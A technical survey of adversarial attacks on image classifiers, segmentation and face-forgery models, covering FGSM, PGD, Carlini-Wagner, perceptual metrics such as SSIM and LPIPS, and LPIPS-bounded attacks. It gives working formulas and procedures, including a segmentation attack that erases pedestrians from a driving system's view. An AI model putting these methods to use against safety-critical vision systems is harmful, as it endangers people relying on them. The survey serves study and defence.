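# Adversarial attacks on images that keep the changes perceptually or semantically plausible

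## Adversarial changes to images and three kinds of stealth

An adversarial attack on an image model is a deliberate change to a picture that makes the model give a wrong answer. The change is called a perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a "hardly perceptible" perturbation could make a deep neural network misclassify an image. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) reproduce an early case in which a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog after the change, but the classifier AlexNet labels it an ostrich.

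Most attacks of this type cap the numerical change to the pixels. This cap is easy to compute but only loosely related to what people see, so other attacks limit the change by an estimate of what viewers notice, or by what a scene could plausibly contain. The same techniques can be used to make a driving system overlook a pedestrian or to alter one's own portrait so that forgery software fails on it.

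### From the loss to the perturbation

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, with three intensities (red, green and blue) for every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It turns this list $x$ into one raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It outputs the class with the highest probability.

During training, a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the prediction for image $x$ fits the correct label $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel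 value. To increase the loss, the attacker raises the pixel values whose entries are positive and lowers those whose entries are negative.

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set the perturbation to

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

so that every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down. In their demonstration on the classifier GoogLeNet, $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record once GoogLeNet has rescaled its input. That was enough to change the label.

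Small changes can be enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose the model were a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If the attacker shifts each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. The largest single change is still $\varepsilon$, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the reasoning to carry over. Their evidence is the success of the one-step attack, which with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ drove one network to an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

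### The standard problem and two ways to attack it

Written as an optimisation problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The condition under the "max" is the norm bound, which caps the numerical size of the perturbation. With $p = \infty$ it limits the largest change to any pixel value, and with $p = 2$ it limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that shared essentially these rules in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018).

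Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for a solution. In the $L_\infty$ version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the bound around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
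3. Project: wherever a value now lies more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the limit. Then return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection onto it. Nothing guarantees that this finds the worst perturbation, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

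The projection is trivial when the limit is a cap on pixel values, but hard when the limit is a distance computed by a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) therefore had to use an approximate projection in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn the problem round. They fix the wrong label $t$ that they want and ask for the smallest change that produces it. A label is awkward for gradient methods because it flips all at once, so they replace the requirement with a function $f$ that is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded, and add it to the objective as a penalty:

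$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit, so the penalty shrinks as the target's logit approaches the highest of the others. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty reaches zero when the two logits are equal; with a larger $\kappa$, the search continues until the target's logit is higher by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to success relative to keeping the change small. On a handwritten-digit classifier, attacks with $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while attacks with $c$ above 1 always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works.

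The penalty form matters here because an attacker can replace the term $\|\delta\|_p$ with any measure of visible difference that has a usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner used only pixel norms, though they conceded that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

### What the attacker knows

PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, as described so far, both use the gradient, and computing it requires access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker has neither. Definitions of black-box access differ. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker submit images and see the labels, perhaps a limited number of times, while Akhtar and colleagues also include attackers who cannot query the target at all. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the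 model completely but does not know how its operator preprocesses images, for instance by blurring them.

An attacker without access to the target model's gradient can use the gradient of a surrogate model, which is either trained to imitate the target or built for the same task. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and submits the perturbed image to the target. If the target also errs, the attack transfers. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

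Attacks usually succeed less often when transferred from one model to another. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD; it classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under the weaker black-box and transfer attacks. A reported attack success rate therefore means little unless we know what access the attacker had. This matters most for someone protecting a portrait, who seldom knows which forgery model a stranger will use.

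### Models that return a picture

An image classifier gives one label for the whole image, while a segmentation model returns a label map that assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. For an image of 512 by 1,024 pixels, the map contains 524,288 labels. An attacker who wants to change some of them and leave the rest alone has to control many more outputs than an attacker who wants a classifier to label a dog as an ostrich.

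A face-forgery model takes in a photograph $x$ and, in many systems, a target attribute $c$ such as blond hair or a smile. It returns a new photograph $G(x, c)$ of the same person with that attribute. Forgeries of this sort are DeepFakes, and DeepFake disruption means altering a photograph in advance so that any forgery made from it comes out visibly damaged. There is no correct label here, so Ruiz and colleagues replace the classification loss with a distance between two outputs. Leaving out the attribute for brevity, they solve

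$$\max_{\eta}\ D\big(G(x+\eta),\, G(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the distance. It is the standard norm-bounded problem with a different quantity to maximise, and PGD works on it with hardly any modification.

### Input, output and detector stealth

When a model outputs an image, "stealthy" can mean several things. The first example is a street scene from a car's camera, with a pedestrian walking beside a wall.

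Input stealth means that a person who looks at the altered frame notices nothing odd. Output stealth means that the label map looks normal even though it is wrong. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, contrast their attack with ordinary ones, which damage the map so badly that anyone can see something has failed. Their attack relabels the pedestrian's pixels as the surroundings, wall near the wall and sidewalk near the sidewalk, and tries to keep every other label as it was. They wanted input stealth as well, so they capped the change to any pixel value at 10, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Someone who sees only the map has no reason to suspect that a pedestrian is missing, but comparing the map with the frame can reveal the omission.

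Detector stealth means that an adversarial image is not flagged by a detector, a separate program that classifies inputs as clean or adversarial. An image that looks normal to people may still be flagged. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, any fixed method for making adversarial examples produces its own distribution of images, and a defender who has samples from it can learn to recognise them. The attacker has the advantage when the detector is fixed first and the attacker can design around it. By 2018, attackers had broken many published detectors this way.

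A woman might add a protective perturbation to a portrait before posting it online. She wants input stealth, because the photograph should still look ordinary. Output stealth would be a failure, since Ruiz and colleagues count a disruption as successful when a viewer notices that the forged image has been altered and so distrusts it. Detector stealth is also somewhat useful to her, because a forger who can tell that a photograph is protected can pick another one or try to remove the protection. Ruiz and colleagues found that blurring was an effective way to remove it when the person adding the protection did not know what blur to expect.

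The two applications therefore have opposite goals for the model's output. A stealthy segmentation attack should produce an output that looks normal, whereas DeepFake disruption should leave the input looking normal but make the output conspicuously broken.

The owner of the portrait still faces a trade-off, because some models require larger changes to the photograph to disrupt, and larger changes are easier to see. Ruiz and colleagues treated an output as disrupted once its $L_2$ distortion reached 0.05. On GANimation, a model that alters facial expressions, their best attack disrupted 34.9% of outputs when the permitted change to the photograph, $\varepsilon$, was 0.05, and 93.9% when it was 0.1.

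### Imperceptible and plausible

An attacker need not keep changes within a norm bound. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest without one. Defenders submit classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers may submit any image. An attack wins if, for example, all the human judges agree that the image unambiguously shows a bird and the classifier confidently answers "bicycle". Judges are needed to label the image because it may not be close to any labelled original. The contest was motivated by a practical problem, which is that a model made robust to small changes to every pixel can still fail when an image is rotated slightly.

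An unrestricted attack has no norm bound on pixel changes, but people must still be able to recognise the content. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly. It requires the attacker to start from an original image, and people who see only the result should not perceive it as modified. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish unrestricted attacks from perceptual ones, which include only changes that nobody can see. A conspicuous patch stuck onto a photograph would be an unrestricted attack but not a perceptual one.

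A change is imperceptible if a viewer cannot tell the original and altered images apart when they are side by side. It is plausible if the viewer can see the difference in that comparison but would find nothing unusual about the altered image on its own. Repainting the wall behind the pedestrian from grey to pale green is perceptible but plausible. What counts as plausible depends on the object. Fazlija and colleagues note that a background wall looks natural in many colours, while a person or the sky looks natural in few.

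Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. In many of their cases, the changes didn't even have to be plausible. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Their argument against requiring indistinguishable changes is persuasive for the street scene, where an observer normally has no unaltered copy of the frame to compare. It is weaker for the portrait, because the woman who posts it has the original and may well refuse a version that changes the colour of her skin, however natural it looks to strangers.

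The literature has no settled vocabulary. Fazlija and colleagues use "imperceptible" to mean something close to plausible, in that people should rate altered images as looking about as modified as unaltered ones from the same source. They deliberately made this standard relative to the source. Many photographs in ImageNet, the collection they use, are old, low-resolution and unevenly lit, so an altered image with the same flaws can pass even though nobody would mistake it for a good photograph.

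## Pixel norms and the scores used to estimate visible difference

An attack may run the model thousands of times, so asking a person at every step whether the latest change is visible would be impractical. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) came close to doing this. A program generated up to 20 altered images at a time, a participant picked those that looked most like the original, and the program built the next batch from the picks. Around ten questions were enough to find a misclassified image, though the study used simple pictures such as handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs.

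Most other attacks replace the person with a formula that compares the two images, usually a norm. Besides $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, attackers use $L_0$, the number of pixels that change, and $L_1$, the sum of the absolute changes. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argued for $L_\infty$ with an example from handwritten digits. Under $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$, some pairs of different digits were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of it. He conceded that $L_0$ and $L_1$ can do better in other examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of $L_\infty$ reasonable but arbitrary, because what people see also depends on how many pixels change. Norms remain in use, and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) is a recent paper on $L_1$.

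### What pixel norms leave out

Engineers have long measured image errors with a close relative of the $L_2$ norm. The mean squared error (MSE) of two images $x$ and $y$ with $N$ values each is the average squared change, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts it to decibels:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

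The 255 is the largest pixel value in an 8-bit image. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. For images of a given size, $L_2$, MSE and PSNR always rank altered versions in the same order, so PSNR adds no information about visibility.

Pixel norms can badly overstate how much a picture has visibly changed. When a photograph moves one pixel to the right, each pixel takes its left neighbour's value, which can differ by nearly the full range at the edge of a dark object against a bright sky. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give two examples from CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels. After a small shift or rotation, a classifier mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck, though a person would still recognise both animals. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed in each picture, and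 the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who searches only within a norm bound of 0.1 would therefore miss both images.

Norms can also understate a change. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list four assumptions that anyone who uses a norm makes about visibility:

- The arrangement of the pixels makes no difference. Shuffling both images in the same way leaves the norm as it was.
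- The relation between the perturbation and the picture makes no difference. The same perturbation has the same norm on any image.
- The signs of the changes make no difference.
- Every pixel counts equally.

All four are false for human vision, and a small calculation shows why the signs matter. Take a photograph on the 0–255 scale in which no value lies within 8 of either end. Make one copy by adding 8 to every value, and a second by adding or subtracting 8 at random, independently for each value. In both copies the $L_\infty$ norm of the perturbation is 8, the $L_2$ norm is $8\sqrt{N}$ and the MSE is 64, so

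$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{64} \approx 30.1\ \text{dB}.$$

The first copy looks like the same photograph with a slightly longer exposure. The second has grain all over it. The grain is easiest to see on a smooth surface such as a clear sky or a cheek. It is much harder to see on gravel or foliage because of masking, an effect in which detail in a picture makes nearby detail less visible.

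Any cap on changes to pixel values sets a minimum PSNR. If every value changes by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is about 28.1 dB. Chen and colleagues' attack on street scenes has a cap of 10, so its PSNR can't fall below about 28.1 dB, wherever in the scene the changes are.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) distinguishes the brightened copy from the grainy one. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the idea that people look at a picture to make out the structure of objects, and that lighting changes leave this structure alone. SSIM compares small patches taken from the same place in both images. For each pair of patches it combines a comparison of average brightness, one of contrast and one of the pattern that remains after brightness and contrast have been removed. In the standard form the three multiply out to

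$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average pixel values of the two patches, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ their covariance, which is large when the patches get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants $C_1 = (0.01\cdot 255)^2 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 = (0.03\cdot 255)^2 \approx 58.5$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The comparison window covers 11 by 11 pixels, with more weight at its centre, and moves across the image one pixel at a time. The score for the whole image is the average over all positions, and two identical images score 1.

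Consider a smooth patch with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 4. Adding 8 to every value moves the average to 128 and leaves the rest alone, so only the brightness part of the formula changes, and SSIM is 0.998. Random changes of plus or minus 8 leave the average where it was, apart from small fluctuations. They add 64 to the variance, which rises from 16 to 80, while the covariance stays at 16 because the noise has nothing to do with the picture. The second half of the formula becomes

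$$\frac{2\cdot 16+58.5}{16+80+58.5}\approx 0.586.$$

On a textured patch with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise has little effect because its variance of 64 is small compared with the patch's variance of 1,600.

| Patch (average value 120) | SSIM after adding 8 | SSIM after random ±8 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, standard deviation 4 | 0.998 | 0.586 |
| Textured, standard deviation 40 | 0.998 | 0.981 |

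Wang and Bovik show the contrast on a real photograph with larger changes. Brightening every pixel by a constant gave an SSIM of 0.982, while randomly adding or subtracting the same constant at each pixel gave 0.403. The MSE was 400 in both cases.

SSIM's designers wanted it to predict image quality, not visibility, and they note that a distortion can be plain to see without being objectionable. Their example is a photograph of a boat with stretched contrast. Anyone can tell it from the original, yet its SSIM is 0.917 because almost all the structure survives. An SSIM close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a change is imperceptible.

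Like the norms, SSIM is too sensitive to small movements of the picture. The horse misclassified as a truck has an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. In Wang and Bovik's test with a portrait of Einstein, a slight shift to the right scored 0.404, while JPEG compression that visibly spoiled the picture scored 0.580. A later variant, complex wavelet SSIM, largely corrects this and gives the shifted portrait 0.933.

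SSIM can also be high when the content has changed. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig and got an SSIM of 0.95 between the original and swapped versions. Adding noise to the original picture gave a lower score, 0.87, though the noisy picture still showed the same person.

### People's answers within a fixed norm

Sharif and colleagues used SSIM to find out how much a person's reading of an image can change while the norm of the alteration stays small. They recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to label 25 small images by choosing among ten categories. They ran a separate study for each of three norms. In each study, one group saw unaltered images and a second saw adversarial images meant to look unchanged. A third group saw images that were about as close to the originals in that norm as the second group's, but were designed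 to mislead people as well as the classifier.

For the $L_0$ study, a member of the team manually edited handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ studies, the researchers used CIFAR-10 photographs and a program that searched for an image that fooled the classifier at the permitted distance. They steered the search towards high SSIM for the second group and low SSIM for the third. The percentages are the average shares of correct labels.

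| Images and permitted change | Unaltered | Adversarial, meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, just under 5% of pixels on average ($L_0$) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Photographs, $L_2$ distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Photographs, $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the clearest case because a few well-placed strokes turn one digit into another, and participants were nearly as confident about the altered digits as about the originals. Nobody should expect a classifier to give the altered digits their original labels, so a defender who trains it to do so is training it to label them differently than people do.

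The results for photographs depend on generous limits. An $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, three times the change in the example above. An $L_2$ distance of 6 over 3,072 values corresponds to a typical change of about 28 steps per value. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted $L_2$ limit in the literature and chose 6 by experiment. They acknowledge that lower limits might prevent people from being misled, but note that they might also prevent attacks from succeeding.

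Their measure is also indirect. If people give an altered image a different label, it looks different to them, but they can also notice a change and keep the same label. Someone who sees a horse under heavy grain will still answer "horse". The study therefore shows that changes within a norm bound can alter what people see in a picture, but not how often a typical attack within the bound is visible. The researchers state that they are not claiming earlier attacks were visible.

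### Colour difference in CIELAB

None of the scores so far is designed around colour. Norms and PSNR treat the red, green and blue values as interchangeable numbers, and researchers often compute SSIM on brightness alone, as Wang and colleagues did in their main test. When they do, a change in hue that keeps brightness constant can leave the SSIM score unchanged.

The International Commission on Illumination designed the colour space CIELAB so that equal distances would look about equally large. To convert an ordinary RGB colour, a program first undoes the curve by which image files encode brightness. It then mixes the resulting light intensities into three standard quantities $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, of which $Y$ is the luminance, and divides each by its value for white, $X_n$, $Y_n$ or $Z_n$. The coordinates are

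$$L^* = 116\,f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)-16,\quad a^* = 500\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{X}{X_n}\right)-f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)\right],\quad b^* = 200\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)-f\!\left(\tfrac{Z}{Z_n}\right)\right].$$

The function $f$ is the cube root, except for very dark colours, where a straight line replaces it. $L^*$ runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, $a^*$ from green to red and $b^*$ from blue to yellow. The simple colour difference is the Euclidean distance between two colours:

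$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2+(\Delta a^*)^2+(\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

Suppose a wall is mid-grey, with red, green and blue all at 128. In the usual sRGB encoding, its CIELAB coordinates are about (53.6, 0, 0). Adding 10 to all three values gives a lighter grey at (57.5, 0, 0), a colour difference of 3.9. Adding 10 to red and blue but subtracting 10 from green gives a faint magenta at (52.1, 11.5, −8.0), a difference of 14.1, which is more than three times as large. Both changes have the same norms and the same PSNR, 28.1 dB, because each value changes by exactly 10. The colour difference produced by a given RGB change also depends on the starting colour. Adding 10 to all three values shifts a dark grey of 40 by 4.7 and a light grey of 200 by 3.6.

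CIELAB falls short of its aim in some regions. In particular, it overstates differences between vivid colours. The later formula CIEDE2000 keeps the space but splits a difference into lightness, chroma (how far a colour is from grey) and hue, and weights each part:

$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\tfrac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\tfrac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

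The primes mark coordinates calculated after the formula stretches the green–red axis for colours near grey, where plain CIELAB understates differences. The divisor for chroma is $S_C = 1+0.045\,\bar C'$, where $\bar C'$ is the average chroma of the two colours. A chroma difference of 10 counts as 6.9 between two greyish colours with an average chroma of 10, but only as 2.2 between two vivid colours with an average of 80. $S_L$ gives less weight to lightness differences among very dark and very light colours, $S_H$ adjusts hue differences, and $R_T$ corrects a distortion among blues. These corrections matter little for the grey wall, where CIEDE2000 gives 3.7 for the brightening and 13.4 for the magenta tint.

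Both formulas compare one colour with another, regardless of where the colours are in the image. If the individual pixel differences are the same, their average is the same for an evenly tinted wall as for one covered in coloured speckles. The average also doesn't depend on the object, although a magenta tint that looks plausible on a wall would look wrong on a face.

### LPIPS, a distance between network activations

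Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) takes its notion of similarity from a neural network that was trained for something else. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it from image classifiers such as AlexNet:

1. Pass both images through the network and keep the internal activations of several layers, five in the case of AlexNet. Layer $l$ produces a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, and at each position a list of numbers, one for each of the layer's channels. A channel responds to a certain pattern, such as an edge in one direction.
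2. At every position, divide the list by its length, so that only the mix of responses remains and their overall strength drops out. Call the results $\hat y^l$ for the first image and $\hat y_0^l$ for the second.
3. Subtract the two lists, multiply each channel's difference by a weight $w_l$, square the results and add them up.
4. Divide by the number of positions, $H_l W_l$, so that layers with large grids don't dominate, and add up the layers.

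As a formula,

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\right\|_2^2,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel. Identical images have a distance of 0. If all the weights are 1, the calculation amounts to comparing the angles between the lists.

To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They then adjusted the weights (1,472 for the network VGG) so that the distances would predict these choices. Much of the agreement with people existed before this adjustment. Across six test sets, unadjusted AlexNet distances matched people's choices 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for $L_2$ and 63.1% for SSIM, while people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. One reason for the gap between AlexNet and the other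 two measures is that people notice blur at once, although it changes pixel values little.

The design of LPIPS also limits what it can measure. Zhang and colleagues used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep the meaning of the scene out of the judgements. The weights therefore come from data about low-level resemblance, which contain little information about whether a sign or a face is believable. Step 2 discards any change that scales all the responses at a position by the same factor. Step 4 averages over the image, so a conspicuous flaw in one corner of a large photograph may barely raise the score. The values also depend on the network, so an LPIPS of 0.2 from AlexNet isn't comparable with 0.2 from VGG.

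Because LPIPS is computed by a neural network, an attacker can fool it as well. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) used gradients to search for small perturbations that maximize the LPIPS distance. With no pixel value changed by more than 0.05, nearly all their test images ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from the originals. Following Laidlaw and colleagues, they treated that distance as a sign of visible change. They describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, which is debatable, because 0.05 is almost 13 steps on the 0–255 scale and allows stronger grain than the random changes of 8 in the earlier example.

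Their other test is more convincing. They took patches from Zhang and colleagues' collection, which records people's choices between two distorted versions of each patch, and perturbed one of the versions by at most 8 steps. On patches that neural networks had distorted, LPIPS's agreement with the recorded choices fell from 83.5% to as low as 68.4%. This assumes that people would have made the same choices after the perturbation, which seems likely for patches already visibly distorted.

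## Attacks bounded by a learned perceptual distance

An attacker can replace the pixel norm with LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network, and search for an adversarial image among all those that are close to the original by this measure. Laidlaw and colleagues developed this idea in 2020, along with a defence based on it. They start from the true perceptual distance $d^*(x_1,x_2)$, which measures how different two images look to people and cannot be computed. People cannot tell two images apart when this distance is at most a threshold $\varepsilon^*$, which may vary from image to image. A perfect perceptual attack would search every image $\tilde x$ with $d^*(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon^*$.

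Laidlaw and colleagues replace the true distance with LPIPS and the varying threshold with a single number $\varepsilon$. They call the result the neural perceptual threat model, a threat model being a definition of the changes an attacker may make. An image $\tilde x$ is a successful attack on a classifier $f$ if

$$f(\tilde x)\ne y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

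where $y$ is the correct label and $\phi(x)$ is one long list of the LPIPS network's normalised activations. This version of LPIPS leaves out the weights that Zhang and colleagues fitted to people's choices, and it takes the square root of the usual sum. A bound of 0.5 here equals 0.25 in the usual formula with all weights set to 1. Neither number is comparable with an LPIPS score that uses the fitted weights.

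To find such an image, the attacker maximises a margin loss under the LPIPS constraint:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \mathcal L(\tilde x)=\max_{i\ne y}Z(\tilde x)_i-Z(\tilde x)_y \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon.$$

As in the Carlini–Wagner attack, the loss is a difference between logits. It becomes positive when the logit of a wrong class exceeds that of the correct class.

### Why a network makes a difficult boundary

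PGD's projection is simple to compute for pixel norms. For $L_\infty$, the program clips each pixel value separately, and for $L_2$, it shrinks the whole perturbation by a single factor.

Neither trick works for LPIPS. Each pixel value affects many activations, so the program cannot correct one value without changing what the others contribute to the distance. The set of permitted images also need not be convex, so a straight line between two permitted images may pass through forbidden ones. There is no formula for the nearest permitted image. Choosing the step is also awkward, because the direction that raises the loss most for a given change in pixels is usually not the one that raises it most for a given change in LPIPS.

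### Perceptual PGD

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) treats the network as linear over short distances. For a small step $\delta$ from the current image, $\phi(\tilde x+\delta)\approx\phi(\tilde x)+J\delta$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, has one row for each activation and one column for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which that activation changes with that pixel value. The best step of LPIPS length $\eta$ then solves

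$$\max_\delta\ (\nabla\mathcal L)^\top\delta\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \|J\delta\|_2\le\eta,\qquad \delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L\|_2}.$$

Suppose an image had only two pixel values, and the loss were equally sensitive to both. If one activation responds to the first value with strength 4 and another to the second with strength 1, then $J^\top J$ has 16 and 1 on its diagonal. The best step changes the second value 16 times as much as the first, whereas an $L_\infty$ step would change both equally. PPGD therefore concentrates the change where the LPIPS network responds only weakly.

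For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $J^\top J$ is a square matrix with 150,528 rows and more than 22 billion entries, which makes it too large to invert in practice. The conjugate gradient method solves $J^\top J\delta=\nabla\mathcal L$ without constructing the matrix, because it needs only the product of the matrix with a series of vectors $v$. To compute each product, the program first estimates $Jv$ by running the network on $\tilde x$ and on $\tilde x+hv$, with $h=0.001$, and dividing the difference in activations by $h$. It then multiplies by $J^\top$ with an ordinary backward pass, as in training. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five iterations and rescale the result to the LPIPS length they want.

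Two approximate projections can bring an image that ends up outside the bound back within it. Newton's method uses the gradient of the distance to estimate how far the image must move to reach the bound, moves it slightly further, and measures the distance again. Two or three rounds are usually enough. Bisection searches the straight line between the image and the original, halving the remaining interval ten times. Both methods return a permitted image, though not necessarily the nearest one.

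### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) lets the search leave the permitted set and charges for it:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \mathcal L(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, LPA turns a constraint into a penalty, but it penalises distance only beyond the bound. Inside the bound the penalty is zero, so the attacker gains nothing by making the change smaller. With a bound of 0.5, an image at distance 0.6 incurs a penalty of $0.1\lambda$.

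LPA starts with the weight $\lambda$ at 0.01 and runs a full round of gradient steps. If the image then lies outside the bound, LPA multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and runs another round, for up to five rounds and a maximum weight of 100. Within each round, the steps shrink from an LPIPS length of $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of that. Each step follows the plain gradient, and LPA uses one extra measurement to find the step size that gives the intended LPIPS length, so it doesn't need to solve a Jacobian system. If the image is still outside the bound at the end, LPA projects it back.

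Both attacks require choosing a network to measure the distance. A self-bounded attack computes LPIPS from the activations of the classifier under attack. An externally bounded attack uses a separate network, for which Laidlaw and colleagues chose AlexNet. They tested all the combinations on one classifier, a ResNet-50 that they had trained with their own defence on ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth class of ImageNet. They halved the bound for self-bounded attacks because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as those from ResNet-50.

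| Attack | Network that measures the distance | Bound | Accuracy left, Newton's method | Accuracy left, bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | The classifier itself | 0.25 | 49.7% | 43.3% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 0.5 | 28.7% | 45.2% |
| LPA | The classifier itself | 0.25 | 53.8% | 39.6% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 0.5 | 2.4% | 4.2% |

LPA's results depended heavily on which network measured the distance. This is probably because an attacker can't change a classifier's answer without changing its activations, and in a self-bounded attack those changes count toward the distance limit. When AlexNet measures the distance instead, the attacker can look for changes to the image that alter the classifier's activations but barely alter AlexNet's. Self-bounded results also can't be compared across classifiers, because each classifier measures distance differently. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used AlexNet's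 distance to evaluate all their models.

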